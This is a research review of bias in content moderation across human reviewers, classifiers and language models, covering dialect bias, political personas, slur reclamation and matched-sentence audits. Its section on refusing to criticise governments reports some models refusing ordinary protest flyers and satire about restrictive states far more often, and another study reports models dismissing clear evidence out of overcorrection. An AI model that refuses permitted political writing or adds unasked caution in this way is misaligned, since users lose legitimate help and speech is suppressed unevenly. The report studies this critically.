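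*q*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ ln[P(*t* | AAE tweet) / P(*t* | standard English tweet)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English (AAE) than with standard English. Before training, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Translating the preference data into AAE didn't remove it either. Associations with explicit labels such as "Black" and "White" changed more easily.

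One of the three methods used a reward model that was also among the 17 Mire and colleagues tested. In their study, it was 5 points less accurate on AAE and preferred mainstream English in both sets of texts. Training Llama 3 with this reward model still changed its associations with AAE speakers very little. This is only one case, and judging a speaker's character is different from judging the quality of an answer, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward model's biases pass directly into the LLM.

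In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 LLMs for overcorrection. They turned questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, into 2,032 pairs of yes-or-no questions about people who had clearly behaved badly. Both questions in a pair gave the same evidence, but only one was about a member of a group stereotyped for that behaviour. The correct answer was always "yes". They counted how often a model answered correctly about the other person but wrongly about the stereotyped one. The rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across the models, while the people they tested never made this error.

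The rate rose from 1.3% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 6.2% in the version trained to follow instructions, and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma 3 27B. Deng and colleagues conclude that later training can cause or worsen the problem. The rate fell in a third model, Mistral, but they set that model aside because its base version answered "no" to most of the comparison questions.

Llama's result has a similar problem. Its base version answered "yes" to 98.4% of the comparison questions, and a model that always says "yes" can't make this error. The later version also made the opposite error, dismissing evidence only when it was about the person who wasn't stereotyped, at the same rate of 6.2%, so its training may have made it less consistent in general rather than more protective of stereotyped groups. Seven other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, provide better evidence of overcorrection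 because they made the first error significantly more often than the opposite one. But Deng and colleagues could not compare those commercial models with their base versions.

Together, these studies suggest that later training adds refusals more readily than it removes underlying associations. None of them measured moderation, where the model's output is a judgment about content. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hate speech labels across training stages.

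Running the existing HateCheck test cases on every released stage of a model such as OLMo would show when a gap between groups appears. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses these cases to audit finished LLMs. They include 421 sentence templates that are worded identically for seven groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people, and have the same correct label for each group. Another 81 templates test reclaimed slurs. At each stage, researchers would need to compare the probabilities of "hateful" and "not hateful", because a base model may not answer the question if it can write freely.

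### Safety training can also reduce bias

Developers do safety training partly because models without it readily produce abuse. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) compares several preference-based methods on a Falcon model. All the methods reduced toxic responses, even to prompts meant to provoke them, and general performance stayed about the same.

*DART* (2026) describes a training method that made a model's writing less hateful on one benchmark (an effect of −0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1) and less toxic on another (−0.39). On HateCheck, the retrained model's responses were less toxic, but a classifier gave them higher hate scores. According to the paper, this happened because the original model had often abstained or refused, whereas the retrained one discussed the hateful posts. The classifier sometimes flagged appropriate discussion as hate,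 the same mistake that moderation services make with people who quote abuse to condemn it.

This is good evidence that safety training can make a model's own writing less harmful, but judging other people's posts is a different task. If training taught a model to avoid the subject of gay people altogether, the model could stop producing anti-gay abuse but become more likely to flag gay users' posts. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that developers can limit this side effect by choosing harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the Pride caption, those would be affectionate uses of the same slur.

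### Written principles

A developer can also write principles for a model to follow and have an LLM use them to compare answers. This reduces the influence of individual annotators, but the developer still chooses the principles. An LLM told to "prefer the answer less likely to offend" would probably favour removing the Pride caption, while one told to "judge a slur by how the writer uses it" would favour leaving it up. If the developer publishes the principles, outsiders can object to them, which is difficult when a preference exists only as a difference between two reward scores.

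A warning against stereotyping can make a model less accurate. Deng and colleagues added a sentence before each question about a stereotyped person. It began "It is not okay to assume" and then named the group and the stereotype. The error rate rose in all 25 models, by 64.3 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B and 2.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. They didn't add a similar sentence to the other question in each pair, so part of the rise could come from a general push towards answering "no". They also tested the sentence only in prompts, not as a principle used in training. Still, a platform that adds a warning about stereotypes to its policy prompt should check whether the model starts to overlook real abuse.

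Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Deng and colleagues note that under Anthropic's constitution, its statement of principles for Claude, the model should remain accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. Claude Opus 4.7 nevertheless rejected clear evidence about the stereotyped person in 10.7% of the pairs where it had judged the other person correctly. Most of those questions concerned everyday situations rather than politics, so the result doesn't directly test the principle.

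Zahraei and colleagues argue that developers are already deciding, through safety training, whether models express values that conflict with Western ones, and are doing so without consulting the communities affected. The researchers take no position on whether models should express such values.

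## Political viewpoint in language-model moderation

Suppose a platform bans dehumanising insults and receives two posts, "Democrats are vermin" and "Republicans are vermin". A model that removes only one shows viewpoint bias, because its decision depends on which political side a post attacks or defends, even though the wording is equally harsh. A model that removes both or neither may be too strict or too lenient, but it treats the two sides alike.

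Over many such pairs, an auditor can calculate:

viewpoint gap = share of attacks on the left flagged − share of equally harsh attacks on the right flagged

Posts that attack each party equally harshly are hard to find. "Vermin" can be used against either party, but "fascist" and "communist" are different accusations. Real examples are also scarce. *SubData* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) combined ten hate speech datasets that record whom each post targets. Only 688 of the 852,433 entries target a political group, and all 688 come from the same dataset.

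### Why questionnaires are a poor guide

Researchers often measure a model's politics with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 propositions. The test converts the answers into two scores, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the test to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all shifted the scores considerably. Random answers average out to the exact centre, so a small model that barely responds to the content of the questions can appear moderate.

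Even a reliable political score might not predict how a model moderates, since agreeing with a proposition about taxes differs from deciding whether an insult breaks a rule. When Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political roles and detect hate speech, the role had a modest effect compared with model size and the group under attack.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding introductions to harmless comments. An introduction mentioning Republicans raised the false positive rate more than one mentioning Democrats, by 0.16 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.88 for Llama 3.1. The comments themselves were identical, so their harshness can't explain the difference. But the effect was small, and the researchers hadn't chosen comments that attacked either party.

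### Giving a model a political persona

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, deliberately changed models' viewpoints. They took 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had each model answer the Political Compass Test as each person. They then picked the people with the most extreme answers and told the model to moderate from their perspectives.

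Civelli and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion) on 10,000 texts, and Idefics3 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion and 32 billion) on 458 memes. Adding personas changed average accuracy on text by at most 1.3 percentage points. The researchers call the changes negligible for both texts and memes, but the smaller Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

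Personas can change how strictly a model moderates while barely changing its accuracy. The larger Llama flagged 36.7% of texts with libertarian-left personas and 31.5% with authoritarian-right ones. Judging by its precision and recall, it caught about 21 more hateful texts per 1,000 with the libertarian-left personas but wrongly flagged about 31 more harmless ones. The extra correct and incorrect flags largely cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

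For a more political test, the researchers used personas from the far economic left and right on the 688 posts in SubData that target political groups.

| Model and persona | Attacks on Democrats flagged | Attacks on Republicans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, left | 54.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama 8B, right | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 32B, left | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 32B, right | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 70B, left | 64.9% | 55.5% |
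| Llama 70B, right | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Attacks on one party may be harsher than attacks on the other, so the gap within a row doesn't prove bias. Comparing a model's two rows is fairer because both sets of personas judged the same posts. Switching from right-wing to left-wing personas moved the gap between the parties by 2.7 points in the smaller Llama, whose left-wing personas were mostly stricter overall. The switch moved the gap by 11.7 points in Qwen and 28.4 in the larger Llama, both of which flagged more attacks on the persona's own side.

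The evidence that this effect grows with model size comes mainly from the two Llama models, since Qwen belongs to a different family. Debevc and colleagues also found that larger models separated political roles more clearly.

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports team leader Gianluca Demartini's view that larger models tend to internalise ideological framings. A simpler explanation is that larger models follow instructions better. The prompt required the analysis to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview", so a model that gave every persona the same verdict would not have been following the prompt.

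Civelli and colleagues report no results on the political posts for a model with no persona, so readers can't tell whether these models favour a side by default. The researchers assigned the perspectives they tested, so the experiment isn't enough to support Demartini's warning that "LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives". Every political post had a "hateful" label, so the results show how much abuse each persona missed but not how many harmless posts it would have removed.

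Platforms that describe a moderator or a community in their policy prompts still face a practical risk, because some of the extreme personas don't sound political. One from the libertarian-left corner is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

### Political text in pretraining

The earlier paper *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can pick up a political lean from its training text without anyone assigning it a persona. The researchers continued pretraining versions of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after filtering out hateful content. They then fine-tuned every version on the same hate speech data with the same settings, so only the political text differed.

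Overall balanced accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%, but performance varied with the target of the hate:

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions did better on hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people, by about one to two points. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning versions tended to be better at detecting hate against white people and men. The scores for white people show a small difference in that direction, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst of the four on hate against men. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

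This is evidence that political text can lead to unequal protection of groups such as Black people and men, which is slightly different from viewpoint bias. A second experiment, on misinformation, came closer to showing viewpoint bias. Left-leaning and right-leaning versions were each stricter about false claims from outlets with the opposite leaning.

Civelli et al. and Debevc et al. assigned personas instead of repeating the pretraining, so their results neither confirm nor refute the link to pretraining text, although Civelli et al. used the same hate speech collection. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) suggests another way to test the link. Tam found a pattern in a model's internal activity that encodes partisan identity, and changed the model's writing by strengthening or removing the pattern. Researchers could strengthen or remove such a pattern in a model with no persona while it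 moderates matched attacks on both parties.

### Refusing to criticise governments

Models also treat political targets differently when people ask for writing help. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Researchers sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address and turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters.

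The models refused to write critical protest flyers or satirical limericks in 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The average concealed large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
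| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The individual rates may be unreliable, because the report's separate breakdown for Taiwan contradicts several of them. For example, it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's president included the statement that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

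The Board couldn't identify the cause. Local laws don't fully explain the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, a permissive place, but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Its training may have led it to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive. Concern for users' safety could also contribute. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places.

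Training text shaped by governments may be another source of political bias. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

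A single test can also go out of date quickly. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that studies free expression, found undue restrictions in six leading systems in February 2024 but more openness in some by April 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks such changes by regularly asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Because the text is encyclopedic, a refusal is probably due to the subject rather than an offensive style.

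Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but the rates for particular subjects changed without any announcement. GPT-4.1 refused much more text about Israel in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post. OpenAI may have been responding to the bill, but the timing alone doesn't show it.

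### From a refusal to a removed post

Refusing to help someone write something is different from removing what they have already said. If a model refuses to write a flyer for a protester in Brisbane, the protester can write it or try another model, but a person whose post is removed loses their audience on that platform. As with the requests to rewrite hateful posts, a model that refuses to write a flyer may still judge an existing one correctly.

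A model's refusals and its moderation decisions could be connected if the same training leads it to treat a subject as risky in both tasks. A refusal could also affect a post directly. If a model declines to judge a post about Xi Jinping, the platform might hide the post until a person can review it.

Researchers could test the connection by writing one flyer, inserting the name of each of the Board's 40 leaders and institutions, and asking the same ten models whether it violates a fixed policy. If the models that refused to criticise a leader were also more likely to flag the flyer about that leader, refusals would be a useful warning sign for moderation. Dai and colleagues took a step in this direction by running their Wikipedia texts through OpenAI's moderation system as well as its chat models, but encyclopedia articles are a poor substitute for angry posts.

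### What would neutral moderation mean?

The University of Queensland's article recommends that "neutral arbiters" oversee high-stakes moderation. Human reviewers aren't necessarily neutral, as the study of Reddit moderators' politics showed, and people disagree about what neutrality requires.

People who want equal verdicts expect equally harsh attacks on either side to get the same decision. Swapping the sides in a post makes this easy to test, but a model can pass by treating both sides equally badly. GPT-5.2 refused requests about permissive and restrictive governments at nearly the same rate, though it refused almost a quarter of them. The Board starts from human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism, so it would not consider this good enough.

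Others ask only for equal rules, meaning that a platform writes one policy for everyone and accepts whatever results from applying it correctly. But neutral wording can still have unequal effects, as with Facebook's rules on protected groups. A ban on denying election results, for instance, will mostly affect supporters of whichever party has just lost and disputes the count.

A third standard is whether the model follows a stated policy. A conservative forum could openly ban insults against conservatives and allow insults against liberals. A model that enforced this rule accurately would fail a test of equal verdicts, but the bias would come from the forum's rule, which members could read and then object or leave. This standard can't be used to judge Civelli and colleagues' personas, because the prompt mentions "specific guidelines" for hate speech but doesn't include any.

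The main objection to fidelity is that a faithful model is only as neutral as whoever writes the policy. Dai and colleagues note that China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", while the Trump administration wants federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral". A model could follow the Chinese requirement perfectly and still suppress criticism of the government. Governments and outside critics also disagree about which threat to worry about. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement about companies secretly training models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise that companies do this speculative, but considers the Board's findings evidence of a real problem.

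Fidelity to the platform's policy seems the best standard for judging a model, because it separates errors in enforcement from bias in the policy, which the platform is responsible for. In practice, the standards often agree. If a policy bans dehumanising insults without mentioning any party, a model that follows it must give "Democrats are vermin" and "Republicans are vermin" the same verdict.

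## The same posts judged by people, classifiers and language models

Platforms can rarely tell which kind of moderation is fairer by comparing error rates from separate studies. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of news comments isn't necessarily better than an LLM that wrongly flags 15% of posts containing slurs, because posts containing slurs are harder to judge. For a direct comparison, each system has to judge the same content. The audits of reclaimed slurs and of five commercial services did this for automated systems, but comparisons that also include people's decisions are rarer.

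### Posts about experiencing racism

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest LLMs of the time, on real posts from a social media platform for neighbourhoods. In these posts, users described being targets of racism. The algorithms disproportionately flagged the posts for removal as toxic, and so did human users.

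*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a dissertation on the same research, compared the posts about racism with accounts of negative experiences unrelated to race. People describing any bad experience tend to use angry or unhappy words, which could themselves get a post censored. Algorithms and people both still censored the posts about racism more.

Most of the extra flags were probably mistakes, unless the rules themselves prohibited such posts. A higher removal rate alone doesn't prove a higher error rate, but someone who reports being called a slur isn't attacking anyone, and there is no obvious reason they would break ordinary rules more often than someone complaining about a noisy neighbour. Haimson and colleagues' survey also suggests mistaken removals, since Black participants described losing posts about racism far more often than conservatives did.

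The machines may have learned this bias from people, whose past decisions often serve as training labels. Or people and machines may react to the same things, such as a quoted slur or any mention of race. Either way, replacing the people with software would not remove the bias.

Having a person check what the software flags is a common safeguard, but its benefit is limited when the person and the software share a bias. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts about racism and 5% of harmless posts about other bad experiences, and that reviewers make mistakes at the same rates, independently of the classifier.

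| The platform removes a post if | Harmless posts about racism removed | Other harmless posts removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags it | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Either one flags it | 19% | 9.75% | 1.9 |
| Both flag it | 1% | 0.25% | 4 |

Removing a post only when the software and a reviewer agree protects nearly all harmless posts, but under this rule those about racism are four times as likely to be removed as the others. Automation bias would weaken this check, because reviewers who defer to the software catch fewer of its mistakes.

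The researchers also found in an experiment that seeing such posts suppressed made Black Americans think worse of the community and their place in it. Lee reports that onlookers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. An error rate counts each wrongly removed post as one mistake, so it doesn't include the harm to people who see the removal.

Reframing the guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence posts about racism, which suggests that this bias doesn't simply follow from their politics. The same remedy may not work on classifiers or language models. A classifier would need retraining on relabelled posts, and when Chance and Chang added definitions to their prompts, some language models got better at judging slurs and others got worse.

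### Which people?

Groups of people also differ when they judge the same content. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) estimated how likely members of different groups were to ask for a comment to be removed. Its statistical model compared answers to the same comment, so a group couldn't appear stricter just because its members had seen nastier comments.

The probability was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. It was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 0.31 for everyone else. Women also asked for removal more often than men.

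Women and Asian participants wanted the comments removed more often than their counterparts did, but did not rate them as more toxic. A team that asks annotators only whether a comment is toxic would miss this difference. A model could match human toxicity ratings perfectly and still leave up more comments than these participants want.

### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared only automated systems, but on a much larger scale. They built hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", a group, a hostile phrase and an ending:

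2 × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings = 958,500 sentences

The groups included races, religions, anti-vaxxers and animal rights activists, and some of the names for them were slurs. The paper gives the number of phrases as 55, but its totals match 54. There were 70 endings, ranging from mild hostility to specific calls for harm, plus the option of no ending. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

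Fasching and Lelkes tested moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. Each system gave scores from 0 to 1. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

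The table gives average scores for the same attacks on two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

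These numbers don't establish which system is right, partly because the same score can lead to different verdicts when services use different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes estimated the thresholds at about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's.

The scores can only be judged right or wrong against a policy, and the researchers deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see each model's own. Many hate speech policies protect religion but not political opinion. Under such a policy, the large difference in OpenAI's scores could be the most accurate result in the table. Mistral's nearly equal scores would look better under a policy that bans dehumanising insults against anyone.

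Lelkes told the Annenberg School for Communication that "some communities are left far more vulnerable to online hate than others". The average scores partly support this. Attacks based on sexual orientation scored 0.822 and those based on race 0.786, compared with 0.557 for education and 0.500 for interest groups. But many policies would also give the last two categories less protection, and the terms for sexual orientation and race included slurs, which can raise a score on their own.

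The paper also treats a wide spread in a system's scores as a sign of inconsistency. The middle half of OpenAI's scores covered a range of 0.747, and the middle half of Mistral's covered only 0.014. This interpretation seems wrong, because the sentences varied from insults to calls for violence, and a system that can tell them apart should give them different scores.

Fasching and Lelkes found a more worrying sign of bias within individual models. They asked the LLMs for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, then estimated the threshold score at which each model switched to "yes" for each group. Mistral Large's threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. It would therefore need a higher score to condemn a sentence with an anti-Black slur than one about Christians.

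These estimates are unreliable for sentences containing slurs. Mistral Large often refused to score such sentences, so its results cover only the ones it scored. Claude's estimated switching point for the worst anti-Black slur was effectively zero, but its average score for hateful sentences with that slur was 1.0, which left too few lower scores to determine where it would have switched.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

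Some of the positive sentences contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people", and these are the closest this experiment comes to the Pride caption. When the slurs were racial, especially anti-Black, Claude scored the sentences from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them from 0.018 to 0.142. A platform that switched from one to the other could reverse its treatment of such posts without changing its rules.

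Fasching and Lelkes classify the sentences as implicit hate, which would make the low scores mistakes. Their reading is reasonable for a stranger's post, but the text doesn't show who is speaking. Claude seems to have reacted to the slur and OpenAI's service to the compliment. Neither reaction would distinguish the gay man's affectionate caption from the same words written with contempt.

Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. The paper counts these higher scores as false positives, including Mistral's scores of more than 0.99 for praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members. OpenAI's service scored such praise at 0.02 to 0.03. A platform that bans praise of hate groups would prefer Mistral's high scores.

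Template sentences have other limits. They come with no photo, thread or author, so they can't test how well an LLM uses such context. Each hostile phrase appears in 142 sentences about every group, so an unusual response to one phrase can shift a whole average. All the sentences were in English, and nobody measured how people would judge them.

The models are also old now, although Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison suggests that newer ones still apply a different threshold from people when judging posts.

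### How the three kinds of moderation differ

All three can enforce a biased rule, so this table covers only the bias that would remain if the rule were fair.

| Question | Human review | Trained classifier | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does bias mainly enter? | Reviewers' beliefs and language skills, and other users' reports | Training posts and their labels; the threshold can change who bears the errors | Training, and gaps in the policy prompt that the model has to fill |
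| Is it consistent or scattered? | Scattered across reviewers, unless they share a blind spot | Consistent, since the same text normally gets the same score | Fairly consistent for one model and prompt, but a new model or wording can change it |
| Can an outsider detect it? | Only with access to posts and decisions | Fairly easily through a public service, but rarely inside a platform | Through tests of a public model, though the platform's own prompt and fine-tuning may be secret |
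| What corrects it? | Clearer guidelines, reviewers who know the dialect, and appeals to someone else | Better data or labels followed by retraining, and sometimes a new threshold | A better prompt, further training, or human review of posts that depend on context |
| How far does one error spread? | Through one reviewer's queue, or further if the decision becomes a training label | To similar posts on every site that uses the classifier | To similar posts on every platform that uses the same model in a similar way |

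Consistency can help or harm a community. Suppose 1,000 people post captions like the one from the Pride march, and three in ten reviewers would remove such a caption. Reviewers would take down about 300. If each of those 300 users appealed to another randomly chosen reviewer, about 210 captions would go back up and 90 would stay down.

An LLM that treated the captions alike would remove all 1,000 or none. If it removed them all, the error would be worse than the reviewers' while it lasted, and appeals to the same model with the same prompt would probably fail. But if somebody noticed the error, a single change to the prompt might restore every caption, whereas correcting the reviewers would mean changing the habits of many people.

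### Do language models reduce bias or amplify it?

Meta argues that AI helps it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content", and that its new systems can adapt to cultural nuance. The Oversight Board welcomed potential benefits of Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and improved moderation in languages with little data, but that is not a finding that LLMs are fairer. The Board also named inherent bias as a risk and questioned whether such systems could protect human rights in a crisis.

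There is some evidence that LLMs improve on older classifiers. In Fasching and Lelkes' experiment, the four general LLMs gave friendly sentences without slurs lower scores than Perspective did. But Mistral's moderation service, which is also built on a language model, did no better than Perspective.

*Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, an undated project page, describes a harder test on a dataset called Drag Queens & White Supremacists. LLMs reached about 70–80% accuracy without worked examples. They did much better when they reasoned step by step and the researchers used 12 or 16 attempts per post, which would be expensive on a large platform. Part of the LLMs' success may come from the prompt's definition of hate speech, which took systemic discrimination into account.

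The neighbourhood posts are better evidence than template sentences because real people wrote them about real experiences. Their wording usually makes it clear that the writer was the victim, yet LLMs still flagged them disproportionately. This is evidence against the idea that reading context will remove bias, though the models date from 2024 or earlier and current ones may do better.

Meta reports that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but that figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether mistakes fell for every group. For example, people might make 100 mistakes, five of them on posts by one small community. If the AI made 87 mistakes, ten of them on that community's posts, Meta could truthfully report a 13% improvement even though mistakes on those posts had doubled.

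In a report published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak makes the opposing case that LLMs can "replicate and amplify already existing biases at scale". This could mean that LLMs treat communities more unequally than earlier systems did, or that they apply the same unequal treatment to more posts. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

Wisniak's main example doesn't establish the first. The example is that platforms have disproportionately treated Palestine-related content as terrorist content. The sources cited are an Oversight Board opinion on calling designated individuals "shaheed" (an Arabic word often translated as "martyr") and a submission to the same inquiry. The inquiry was about a rule, and a biased rule would cause trouble whether people or LLMs enforced it.

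One Meta employee told the Guardian that faster systems let mistakes happen at greater scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). The concern is well founded, since LLMs have already taken over half of Meta's human review requests. Speed alone doesn't increase the share of posts judged wrongly, but it leaves less time to notice a problem before it affects many people.

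Wisniak also warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many platforms adapt the same few models and so inherit the same biases. If five platforms each have a 30% chance of wrongly removing the Pride caption, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five remove it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all use one model that makes the same decision everywhere, the chance is 30%. The average number of removals is 1.5 either way, but when the shared model removes the caption, its author may have nowhere else to post.

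Fasching and Lelkes' results complicate this warning. The leading models disagreed sharply, so platforms that chose different suppliers would not have shared a single standard. However, the two Mistral products both gave high scores, which fits the idea that a developer's choices carry over from one system to another. The extent of any monoculture depends on how many platforms use each model, which their experiment didn't measure.

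Wisniak's argument that human moderators are more accountable than LLMs is only partly convincing. Outsiders can test a public LLM on thousands of matched posts, which they can't do with a platform's reviewers. But a user whose post was wrongly removed needs someone to correct the decision. One Meta employee quoted by Harrison Dupré said it had become much harder to reach a person who could help, especially in a nuanced case.

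Wisniak accepts that LLMs could improve moderation if they sorted simple cases or offered second opinions while people made the final decisions. The report also recommends using several models, and Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining models to reduce differences between groups. Using more than one model should help when only one of them misreads a post. It would help much less for the people who described racism on the neighbourhood platform, because the algorithms and the users shared a bias.
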